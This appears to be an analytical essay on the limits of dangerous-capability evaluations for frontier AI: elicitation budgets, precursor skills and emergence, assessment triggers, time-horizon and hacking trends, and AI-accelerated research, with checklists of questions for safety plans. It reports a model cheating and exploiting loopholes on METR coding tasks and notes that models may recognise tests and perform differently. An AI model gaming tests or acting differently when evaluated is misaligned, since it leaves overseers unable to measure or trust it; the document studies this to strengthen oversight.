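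The token budget also has to be large enough for the length of the task. AISI finds that the number of tokens a model needs grows roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. A model needs millions of tokens for a task that would take a person an hour, and billions for one that would take a week. "The Last Ones", AISI's other simulated attack, would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with less than 30 million tokens. A model given 2 million tokens for such a task will fail however capable it is. AISI has tested this relationship only for hacking and software, and is now trying to define the smallest budget at which failure is evidence that a model lacks the ability.

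Fine-tuning on good demonstrations also tightens the bound, but *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from Redwood Research, where Greenblatt works, describes mundane ways it could fail. A model might do better with strategies no human would use than by copying human examples, or it might need more examples than the testers have. Both problems get worse as models overtake the people who write the examples.

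A model may also recognise a test and perform differently, and none of this evidence rules that out.

METR has testers declare at the end that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. Ideally, another team then tries to make such an improvement. Of these checks, the second team's attempt comes closest to what a real attacker would do, because that team does not share the first team's assumptions about what the model cannot do.

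### Could attackers get more out of the model than its developer?

A developer can reply that it knows its model better than almost anyone who might misuse it. It has the weights and a staff who have spent months training the model, and it can fine-tune the model further. METR's GPT-4 experiment gives this some support. METR started with the model OpenAI had already trained, then added better tools and a second model that picked the best of eight possible actions at each step. The success rate rose from 30 to 38 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. METR took this as tentative evidence that outsiders will struggle to improve dramatically on a model whose developer has already trained it well for such tasks.

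METR acknowledged that the evidence has gaps. It could fine-tune only through OpenAI's public service, and it left many obvious techniques untried. OpenAI may also have worked much less on the skills needed for dangerous tasks than on the everyday skills METR tested. METR expected that substantial room for improvement remained.

A professional tester will probably get more out of a model than a single attacker with little skill would. But AISI points out that attackers differ greatly in technical ability, subject knowledge and access to computing power, and a public model has many users. METR notes that if another team tried 100 strategies, one of them might produce a large gain within a week, and it does not expect testers to rule this out. Testers also cannot try techniques that nobody has invented yet.

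Attackers also have a cost advantage. A developer has to run many tasks several times each to get a reliable score, whereas an attacker needs to succeed only once at one task. In AISI's hacking tests, a run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, so the $50,000 that Karnofsky gave his imaginary weapon-maker would pay for about 5,000 attempts. Repeated attempts probably help less with the biological advice the weapon-maker needs, but a criminal group trying to break into a company's network could use all of them. A government that had stolen a model's weights could spend far more than any developer spends on testing.

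A developer's advantage in drawing out a model's capabilities matters only if the developer uses it. A company may have an excellent elicitation team and give it only two weeks to test a model before launch. An argument based on this advantage therefore has to rest on what the testers did with the particular model, and a safety plan that relies on that argument should say how much time and money they had.

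### Questions to put to a plan

- **Which version did the testers use, and how often did it still refuse?** "Low-refusal" is not an answer without a rate.
- **Did they fine-tune the model for the dangerous task, and where did the examples come from?** Examples from an earlier or weaker model can leave much of the skill hidden.
- **Did the model have the tools that an attacker would have?** If the testers removed internet access, the plan should explain why the result still applies.
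- **Was the score still rising when the budget ran out?** The plan should show scores at several budgets, and the largest should be realistic for a task of that length.
- **Who read the failed runs, and how many failures were avoidable?** A developer that cannot say has probably counted some of its own bugs as evidence of safety.
- **Has anyone tried to beat the result?** This could be another team with time to work on the same model. The developer could also run its methods on a model with a hidden skill.
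- **How large an elicitation gap does the safety buffer allow for?** The allowance should come from measurements on recent models, and the developer should revise it when a new model gains more from extra computing time than the last one did.

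## Whether easier, testable skills appear before the dangerous ones

Even a perfect test of a dangerous task would give no advance warning, because a model that passes it already has the dangerous capability. Developers therefore test for a precursor capability, an easier skill that they expect to appear before the dangerous one, and base the alert on that skill.

Gekker and colleagues propose that testers choose a skill by starting from a decision, working out who might attack what, and looking for the skills that would make the most difference to that attacker. In their example, an official must decide whether to allow an AI system that might help a software developer attack the power plant or other critical infrastructure where the developer works. Moving from one computer to another inside the network without alerting the security software is a better skill to test than general programming,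 which the developer can already do. The attack depends on this movement, and most developers cannot do it. Gekker and colleagues recommend testing both at the level where the skill becomes dangerous and within a margin of that level, so that testers can follow a model's progress.

A bottleneck of this kind is useful for early warning because a model can't carry out an attack before it has a skill the attack requires. At worst, it gains both abilities at once. Biology exam questions don't provide this assurance, because a model could conceivably coach a novice well and still do badly on them. A bottleneck can't serve as a precursor, however, if a model finds a way round it.

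Some precursors are very general, such as a model's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model can complete with a 50 percent success rate. METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, and judged the model a low-risk improvement on earlier ones. METR was assessing the risk that a model might automate AI research, or copy itself and run outside anyone's control. The assessment uses tasks of a few hours as a proxy for projects that would take people far longer.

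### Three ways the sequence can go

In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that this reasoning assumes that a measurable precursor exists and that testers will detect it before the dangerous capability emerges. Both assumptions depend on a large enough gap in difficulty between the precursor and the dangerous capability.

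Safety plans count on a precursor skill appearing first, a scheduled test detecting it, and the developer getting its safeguards working before the dangerous capability emerges.

The warning fails if the gap is smaller than the developer expected. Suppose a developer tests at every 4x increase in effective compute, and the dangerous skill appears at 3x the effective compute of the precursor. If a model falls just short of the precursor at one test, by the next it will have about 1.3x the effective compute at which the dangerous skill appears, so the developer will discover both skills at the same test.

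The dangerous capability may also emerge with no precursor before it. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that a third factor, such as better elicitation, could produce both skills at once. A case they cite elsewhere shows how large the effect of better elicitation can be. In one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5 percent of the instances of a common type of memory flaw in software. With a new scaffold from Google's Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71 percent in a single attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. A scaffold that good would probably improve performance on easy and hard hacking tasks together, so a developer relying on the easy tasks for early warning would get no advance notice.

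A dangerous task may need several component skills, and a model that narrowly fails the test of each one looks safe. If instructions or examples in the prompt slightly improve all of those skills, the model may manage the whole task.

If the easier skills appear only shortly before the dangerous ones, a developer can test more often or leave a larger buffer. If they do not appear first, neither measure helps, and the developer has to find the dangerous capability itself in the finished model. That may be enough to prevent misuse, because the developer can still decide not to release the model, provided nobody has stolen the weights. It is not enough for a model that might act against its developer's wishes, because training it and using it inside the company may already be dangerous.

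This shows that the warning could fail, but not how often. The closest evidence on its frequency comes from a dispute about whether language models gain abilities suddenly.

### Do abilities arrive suddenly?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. In the paper's graphs, scores stay at the level of guessing while training computation grows many times over, and then climb steeply. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on simple arithmetic until training computation reached about 2 × 10^22 operations, and Google's LaMDA models until it reached about 10^23. LaMDA therefore needed about five times as much computation for the same ability, a difference that would use up most of a 6x buffer.

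Another of their cases is a test of word meaning called Word in Context. GPT-3 did no better than guessing even at its largest size, and its developers suggested that the model's design might be the cause. Google's PaLM later succeeded with the same basic design and roughly ten times the computation, so GPT-3's developers had misjudged what the ability required.

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps came from the scoring. Suppose an answer has ten parts, and a model gets each part right with the same probability, independently of the others. If the test gives credit only if all ten parts are right, the model's expected score is that probability raised to the tenth power.

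| Chance of getting each part right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 95% | 59.9% |

The left column rises steadily, while the right column stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. A small test can miss the early part of that rise. A model that gets each part right 60 percent of the time would more likely than not score zero on 100 questions.

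Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on arithmetic with the GPT-3 family. When they counted how many digits were wrong instead of requiring a perfect answer, scores improved smoothly with model size. When they kept the all-or-nothing scoring but used many more questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, they found that over 92 percent of the reported emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing measures. They also produced sudden jumps in image models by choosing a strict enough measure. They claimed only that some of the reported cases came from the choice of measure, not that language models never gain abilities suddenly.

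Later work found jumps that better scoring did not remove. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models and gave them twelve tests. On eight, scores rose steadily from the start. On the other four, which were exam questions and mathematics problems in English and Chinese, models did no better than guessing until their loss (how badly they predict text) fell to about 2.2, and then scores began to climb. The exam questions showed the same pattern when scored by the probability the model gave to the right answer, which allows for partial progress. The Brier score, another graded measure, began improving earlier, but Du and colleagues caution that a better Brier score does not always mean a model has improved at the task.

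*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) still found emergence on two standard tests when it used a graded measure. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in several graded measures at once, though only in small models. A survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that the choice of measure explains some of the reported jumps but not all. It says that researchers have not yet settled which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change inside the model.

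### What the dispute means for a warning

If the skills that make up a dangerous capability improve smoothly, a developer can see the danger coming by measuring them separately. Karnofsky's example set the danger threshold at a 10 percent chance that a novice succeeds. In the table, a model reaches that threshold on a ten-step task when it gets each step right about 80 percent of the time. At 60 percent per step, a developer that counts only completed runs would see almost no successes, while one that scores each step would have seen the model improve from 50 to 60 percent and could then watch it reach 70. This is a strong argument for testing components, using many questions and giving credit for partial success.

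Steady progress on each step of an attack does not guarantee that the danger grows gradually. An attack either succeeds or fails, and Snell and colleagues point out that in many policy settings the measure that matters may be all-or-nothing. If a model's success rate on each step of a ten-step task rises from 70 to 90 percent, it becomes about twelve times as likely to complete the whole task. These figures are only illustrative, because real mistakes are not independent and a person can often go back and correct one. But a developer that extrapolated from whole-task success rates while they were still low would badly underestimate the next model.

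If the skill really does jump, testing it directly gives no notice, so any warning has to come from a different skill that appears first. Most of the dispute follows one skill at a time and does not address this. The results of Du and colleagues are more useful here because they compare twelve tests in the same models. They partly support the case for precursors, since models improved on the easier tests while still scoring at chance on the harder ones. But steady progress on the easier tests did not show at what loss the harder ones would begin to improve. The four hard tests covered different subjects in two languages, yet scores on all of them began to rise at about the same loss, so a developer that had chosen one as the precursor of another would have had no warning. That looks like the third-factor scenario, although these models were small by today's standards and their scores climbed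 gradually once they rose above chance.

Snell and colleagues also propose a way to forecast a jump. They found that a weak model starts to succeed at a task earlier in pretraining if it is fine-tuned on the task rather than just prompted, and earlier still if it is fine-tuned on more examples. They fitted a curve to this relationship and extended it back to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt, to estimate when a model would begin to succeed without fine-tuning. On four standard tests, the estimates were in some cases accurate for models trained with up to four times more computation than those used to fit the curve.

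Forecasting 4x ahead is real progress, but it would not give much notice. It covers one interval in Anthropic's 2023 schedule and leaves no margin for the response. The forecast estimates when scores will start to rise, not when they will reach a dangerous level. It also needs examples of the task, which developers may not have for weapons. And if a fine-tuned version of the current model already succeeds, anyone who steals the weights can fine-tune it too, without waiting for the next model.

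### When models pass the tests too early

A precursor test has to be easier than the dangerous task, so a model will normally pass it while still harmless. Once scores are near the maximum, the test cannot distinguish a model that has only just mastered the precursor skill from one that is close to being dangerous.

This happened to Anthropic's quick biology tests, and the company calls the result a "zone of ambiguity". Its capability thresholds turned out to be much less clear than it had expected. In some cases it could tell that a model was approaching a threshold but not whether the model had passed it. This uncertainty left it with a weak case for asking governments and other companies to act.

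An obvious solution is a test much closer to the real danger, such as the laboratory trial that Anthropic supported. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, eight weeks in a laboratory. Participants worked alone, with a harmless virus, on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The others could use the internet but not AI.

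Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). Nine successes are too few for a firm conclusion about whether AI helped. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had little more than a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

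Pooling all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval of 0.74 to 2.62, which runs from a slight hindrance to more than a doubling. Partial progress was clearer, with the AI group doing better at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. As with the arithmetic scores, the researchers saw an improvement when they graded steps but not when they counted finished work.

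These results suggest that, for this danger, the precursor skill appeared well before the dangerous one. Models were already outscoring experts on biology benchmarks, yet novices who used them gained little in the laboratory. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The quick tests may well have given an early warning, but they could not show how early it was. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, because people are getting better at using AI and someone could build more specialised tools on top of the models.

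The trial was also slow. It began in late June 2025, and the paper appeared in mid-February 2026. The newer models GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came out before the last session, and the researchers added them part-way through. Even if effective compute grew by only 15x a year, it rose almost 6x between the first session and the paper, about the size of Anthropic's entire 2023 buffer.

A trial on an old model could still help if it linked scores on a quick test to effects on real people, because the developer could then infer the next model's effect from its score. That works only while models score differently on the quick test. Once every new model passes, the trial's result is of little use for later models until the developer has a harder quick test.

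### One model, three readings

General measures such as METR's time horizon can also stop being usable. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day. The model often broke the rules or exploited loopholes. METR (2026) calculated the time horizon in three ways, each treating those runs differently.

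| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon (50% success) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The lowest estimate puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer. The highest is nearly seven working weeks, 24 times the lowest. If a plan had set its alert threshold at 50 hours, the choice of scoring rule alone would have determined whether the alert was triggered.

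None of the three treatments is obviously right. When a model exploits a loophole, the run doesn't show whether it could have done the task properly. Discarding those runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most useful for measuring a strong model, which is why the interval becomes so wide. The longest tasks take a person about a day, so a horizon of 71 hours is an extrapolation.

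METR does not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. It based its judgment of the model partly on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. But a trend can only indicate what a typical next model would do, and an early-warning test is meant to catch a model that departs from the trend.

### Questions to put to a plan

- **Why should this skill appear before the dangerous one?** The best answer is that the attack is impossible without it. If the two skills have merely gone together so far, the plan should show that they appeared in the expected order across several earlier models.
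- **How wide is the gap, and how does the developer know?** It has to be wider than the growth between two tests. A developer can't measure it directly for a weapon, but it can measure the gap between similar pairs of harmless skills.
- **Could one improvement bring both skills at once?** A new scaffold or training method is the likeliest cause. The plan should require a fresh assessment when one appears, whatever the schedule says.
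- **Does the test give credit for partial success?** If it counts only perfect answers or completed tasks, the developer should say how many attempts it ran and what success rate they could have detected.
- **What happens when models start to pass?** The developer should have a harder test ready, or treat the capability threshold as crossed until it has one.
- **How long does the most realistic test take?** If a stronger model will be out before the results, the plan should say how they apply to that model.
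- **How does the developer score a run in which the model cheats?** It should decide before it sees the results, and publish the score under each method if the choice changes the answer.

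## How far capability can grow between two assessments

Even a developer with good tests runs the full set only occasionally. Between assessments it relies on the last result, so it has to define in its plan what event makes that result out of date. Developers usually choose a rise in training compute, a set date, a planned release or a jump in general benchmark scores.

### What sets off a new assessment

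A compute trigger works well for large pretraining runs, because the developer knows in advance roughly when a run will reach 4x and can schedule the test. It works badly for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and the developer reinforces whatever worked, because this can add a lot of skill with little computation. Suppose a model took 100 units of computation to train, and the developer then uses 10 more on reinforcement learning with hacking tasks. The total has risen by a tenth, far short of the 4x that would trigger a test, but the model may now be much better at breaking into computers. Barnett and Thiergart note in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that better algorithms and later enhancements can produce a dangerous capability with no increase in total compute.

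To track effective compute, which is meant to solve this problem, the developer has to measure how much the model has improved. That measurement is the purpose of the assessment that the trigger is supposed to start. If the developer estimates the improvement from ordinary benchmarks, it will miss a gain that appears only in hacking.

When assessments are scheduled by date, nobody has to measure anything to know when one is due, and nobody can dispute it. But how much capability grows between two dates depends on the pace of research. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express. A company working at that speed could train several new models between two half-yearly assessments.

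Testing before each release protects the public from unchecked models, but it does not cover theft or the developer's own use. In the system card (the document a developer publishes about a new model's abilities and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports that its staff had an early version from February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company announced the model. Early signs in training had worried Anthropic enough that, for the first time, it spent 24 hours checking whether a model might damage internal systems before giving it to staff widely. Clymer, Duan and colleagues pointed out in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) that the American and British government institutes assessed models only before external release and had no way to track the ones that companies used internally.

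A jump in general benchmark scores can reveal an improvement, whatever its cause, and benchmarks are cheap to run. Anthropic combines hundreds of them into a single index, adapted from Epoch AI's, and looks for changes in how fast it rises. The index is least precise for the strongest models, because most of the benchmarks are too easy for them. Anthropic also warns that a different but equally reasonable set of benchmarks could change Mythos Preview's score. An average over hundreds of tests can also hide a large gain in one skill.

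A plan can require testing at whichever of these events comes first, as Anthropic's 2023 policy did with compute and time. A model could still become much better at one dangerous skill without triggering a test under any of the four, if it was for internal use, was trained further by reinforcement learning soon after the last assessment, and improved only slightly at everything else.

### The case for steady growth

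Long intervals between assessments are less worrying if capability grows predictably. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* makes the best case that it does, under the name "approximate continuity". The paper expects no large jumps in general ability as long as inputs increase steadily. This still allows for some surprises, provided they are rare, stay within a narrow skill, and do not take a model from complete failure to reliable success in one step.

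Part of the argument for expecting gradual progress is that thousands of people working towards one goal split it into many smaller problems. If progress depends on solving all of them, a breakthrough on one still leaves progress limited by the others. If one solution can stand in for another, overall progress is the sum of many gains, which varies less than any single gain. Grace and colleagues searched history for technologies that suddenly made more than a century's normal progress and found several, but not many for such an extensive search.

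The rest of the argument draws on studies of language models. Ruan and colleagues (2024) found that something like general competence rose smoothly over a 100,000-fold range of computation. Gadre and colleagues (2024) predicted a model's average error on 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using a twentieth of the computation that went into training it. Scores on individual tasks do jump, but the DeepMind researchers found only a few cases of a score rising from chance to above 90 percent. The two they describe both came with roughly a tenfold rise in training computation.

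This is good evidence about averages, but safety plans are about particular skills. Owen (2024) found that forecasts of broad benchmarks over a tenfold rise in compute could be wrong by up to 20 percentage points, and that individual tasks were often unpredictable even when the average was not. If a developer forecast that its next model would score 35 percent on a precursor test with an alert threshold of 50 percent, an underestimate of 20 points would mean that the model crossed the threshold.

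The DeepMind researchers also admit two weaknesses. Many studies of sudden gains keep the scaffold fixed while the model grows, so better scaffolds might produce larger jumps than the studies show. Researchers also may not find a measure that shows smooth progress until after they have seen the jump, which is too late to warn a developer.

The spacing of the tests also matters. A developer that tested at every fourfold increase would have had an assessment partway through each of the two tenfold jumps, while one that waited for the finished model would have seen the skill appear all at once.

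### Six months of growth in time horizons

Approximate continuity does not limit how fast capability grows in calendar time. The best known record of that growth is METR's 50 percent time horizons. METR's January 2026 table gave a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, while more recent readings put it at about four months. The table below shows how much a horizon grows between two assessments at these rates, and at two rates that AISI has estimated for hacking tasks.

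| Doubling time | Growth in 3 months | Growth in 6 months | Growth in 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days (METR, January 2026) | 2.0x | 4.1x | 17x |
| 4 months (recent readings of METR's data) | 1.7x | 2.8x | 8x |
| 4.7 months (AISI, hacking, February 2026) | 1.6x | 2.4x | 5.9x |
| 8 months (AISI, hacking, November 2025) | 1.3x | 1.7x | 2.8x |

Anthropic's 2025 policy used software tasks that take a person 2 to 8 hours as a checkpoint. Suppose a developer assesses a model with a horizon just under 2 hours and tests a new one six months later. If the horizon doubles every four months, the new model's horizon is about 5.6 hours, and the developer catches it within the 2-to-8-hour range. If it doubles every 89 days, the new model's horizon is a little over 8 hours, and the developer has missed the checkpoint.

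In practice, the best models were in the band for about ten months. OpenAI's o3 had reached it in April 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6, with a horizon of around 12 hours, was past it by February 2026. The horizon grew sixfold over that period, doubling about every four months. A developer assessing its models every six months would have run one or two assessments in that time.

Hours of human work are an uneven measure of difficulty for AI, though. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks lasting 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, while beyond 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models were still progressing through the easier range in 2024, which may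 explain some of the rapid doubling since then. That is a reason to use the four-month doubling time rather than the 89-day one when planning for long tasks.

A bigger dispute is how well the horizons reflect performance on real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam reports that, in OpenAI's data on its own research tasks, the length of task that models completed 80 percent of the time grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. Naam attributes this to benchmarks favouring tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, while real work is messier. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds more open-ended tasks. Models are still weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated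 Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

How reassuring this is depends on the danger. The slower trend may be the better guide for research programmes, which need judgement about what to try next. A cyberattack either gets into the system or fails, so developers can use reinforcement learning to train models to hack, much as they do for coding. Developers should therefore plan for the faster rate in hacking.

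### The record in hacking

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then far exceeded both trends. A safety margin that allowed for a fourfold rise in task length would have lasted 16 months at the first rate and a little over nine at the second.

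Leaving out any single model kept the February estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. But only six of AISI's tasks take an expert 8 hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 completed five of them on every attempt, so the tests cannot show how far above the trend the two models are. AISI does not know whether they are a one-time jump above the trend or the start of a faster one.

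AISI then received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a version saved later in its development. The newer checkpoint completed "The Last Ones", the simulated attack on a company network, in 6 of 10 attempts, against 3 of 10 for the earlier one. With so few runs, two equally capable checkpoints would by chance show a difference at least that large in the newer one's favour nearly one time in five. But the newer checkpoint also completed "Cooling Tower", where the earlier one had failed, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI concluded that notable jumps in capability can occur without a new release. A plan that calls for one assessment per named model would not have required the second test.

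People disagree about how large the jump from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview was. *How good is Mythos?*, a newsletter essay, points out that Opus 4.6 had already come very close to finishing "The Last Ones", so a small improvement could be enough to complete the attack.

The change was much larger in writing exploits, the code that turns a software flaw into a working attack. Opus 4.6 had exploited flaws in the Firefox browser only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic turned the exercise into a formal test, Mythos Preview succeeded very reliably, although the test left out some of the browser's defences. Almost all its successes used the same two flaws, but it still did better than the older models when Anthropic removed them. In all, it could exploit four different flaws, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, unreliably. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks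 and also found a major advance in exploit development.

These results challenge approximate continuity. In exploit writing, one new model went from almost always failing to succeeding reliably, which is close to what the DeepMind researchers said should not happen. Their other safeguard is that a jump in one skill does little harm while a model still lacks the rest. But Opus 4.6 already had most of the skills for a complete network attack, so missing skills were less of a limit on the new model.

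### Anthropic's explanation of the jump

Mythos Preview also raised the question of whether AI had begun to speed up its own development. One of Anthropic's thresholds is a model's ability to compress two years of AI progress into one. When the company fitted a trend to its index of benchmarks, the slope leading up to Mythos Preview was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier slope, depending on where it placed the change in slope. Taken alone, this result could mean that AI had already doubled the pace of progress.

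Anthropic gave four reasons why it did not. Staff who had worked on the model said that the advances came from human research, without significant help from the AI models available at the time. A bend in the trend also reflects the help that earlier models gave, so it is weak evidence of what Mythos Preview itself could do. Staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but research also needs computing power for experiments, and Anthropic calculated that this gain would less than double overall progress. Several early reports of major discoveries by the model turned out, on inspection, to describe smaller contributions.

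The first reason is the most direct, but Anthropic said it was the hardest to support in public because the details would help competitors. It shared more details with outside reviewers. Later evidence fits the account fairly well. According to an Anthropic statement quoted in a comment on *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, Claude Opus 4.7, released after Mythos Preview, scored only about 1.0 index point above the old trend line, compared with 5.8 for Mythos Preview. A single human discovery could produce that pattern. But Opus 4.7 was the weaker of the two models, so its score does not show that progress at the frontier had returned to the old pace.

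The old trend rose 13.6 points a year, so the 5.8-point jump amounts to about five months of progress arriving early. Even if the jump was a one-off, a plan that allowed six months for building safeguards would have had about one month left.

The second reason is sound, but it exposes a weakness in the method. If the trend bends because earlier models helped build later ones, Anthropic can measure how much a model speeds up research only after that model has helped build its successor. Any warning from a threshold that depends on this measurement will come one model late.

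Later evidence has weakened the third reason most. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain of about 40x, roughly ten times the fourfold gain it saw. By October, staff using its best internal model reported a gain of about 12x, and METR estimated that the company's overall pace had roughly doubled. The surveys may explain part of the difference, because METR regards the 12x figure as very weak evidence. Some of the acceleration may also have causes other than AI. But if METR's estimate is right, Anthropic's formula probably understated how much its models would speed up research.

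In April 2026, Anthropic said that it held its conclusion with less confidence than for any earlier model. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had on July 15, fourteen weeks after the April judgement, were already past the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. By the time the review came out, almost four months after July 15, Anthropic had finished training at least two more models.

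### When the models speed up the research

METR's wider study, which estimates a 1.9x speedup at Anthropic, is the best evidence that AI is changing the growth rate. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next twelve months but has little confidence in that finding, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR's speedup figure is higher than the 1.7x reported in Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 because it includes newer, unreleased models.

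There are substantial reasons to doubt the estimated speedup. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate runs from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4x when the analysis includes other companies' models. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the speedup. The index consists largely of tasks with clear answers, so Naam's objection to METR's horizons also applies to it.

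Outsiders cannot settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he says that publishing what drives the speedup could show other companies how to go faster.

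An assessment schedule based on past growth can be too slow if AI speeds up research. Suppose time horizons are doubling every four months, and a developer that assesses its models every six months plans for 2.8x growth in between. If a new internal model doubles the pace of research halfway through the interval, the horizon grows 1.7x in the first three months and 2.8x in the next three, or 4.8x in total. Such a speedup becomes more likely as models get closer to being able to do AI research, so growth may be fastest just as a model nears that threshold.

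Whether the pace would keep rising depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* uses a standard model from economics:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

A is the efficiency of AI software, I is the amount of research effort, and θ is a constant. β measures how much harder improvements become as the software gets better, and λ measures how much extra effort helps. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, better software means more research effort, so I rises in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, each improvement makes the next one come faster, and if λ is smaller, progress slows down.

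Erdil and colleagues (2024) estimated the ratio of λ to β for several kinds of software. For chess programs, which have the best data, they got 0.83 (standard error 0.15), which suggests that progress would slow. In other fields, including computer vision and reinforcement learning, the median estimate was above 1, but the data were too poor to rule out a value below 1. The model leaves out the computing power that experiments need, which biases its growth estimates upward, but it holds the number of chips fixed, which biases them downward. It also describes full automation, whereas METR found that Anthropic's researchers still use AI mainly as an assistant.

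Clymer and colleagues call the resulting danger "adaptation lag", meaning that safety measures and governments fall behind the models. They estimate that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare. The DeepMind researchers answer that AI will have to speed up the safety work too. METR's November update gives a reason to doubt that it can. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America. If models can speed up well-defined engineering but cannot yet design a good test, they will speed up the growth of capabilities but not the work of measuring them.

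### Forecasting the next model

A developer can also try to predict what its next model will be able to do. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, proposes that companies tell governments, before a large training run, how capable they expect the model to be and whether it will approach a risk threshold. Officials could compare the forecast with the planned computation, data and training time, and ask questions if they seemed inconsistent. During the run, the company would watch for results that differed from the forecast.

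A forecast can also trigger an assessment. If a half-trained model already does better than the developer predicted for the finished one, the next assessment should start at once. Anthropic's 24-hour check on Mythos Preview worked somewhat like this, because signs during training prompted it.

A forecast is a much weaker reason to postpone a test. The people best placed to predict progress have recently underestimated it. AISI's first hacking trend held for three months. According to thezvi's newsletter post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, expected a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year.

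A developer can at least measure how wrong its own forecasts usually are. When Anthropic checked its index, it refitted the trend as of each earlier release, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model had looked like a break from the trend. A developer could do the same with its precursor tests and use the size of its past errors to decide how much of the safety buffer to reserve for surprises.

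### Questions to put to a plan

- **Which events start a new assessment, and does the earliest one count?** A plan with only one trigger should explain how it would notice growth that the trigger misses.
- **Does the plan cover models that only staff use?** The assessment should come before wide internal use, and the plan should say how long that use can last before anyone outside the company examines the model.
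- **What happens after a round of reinforcement learning?** The developer should test for the skills it has just trained, however little computation the training took.
- **How much growth does the plan expect between assessments, and from what data?** For hacking, the figure should allow for models like Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which far exceeded the trend.
- **Could a model pass right through a checkpoint between two tests?** The band should be wider than the growth expected in one interval at the fastest plausible rate.
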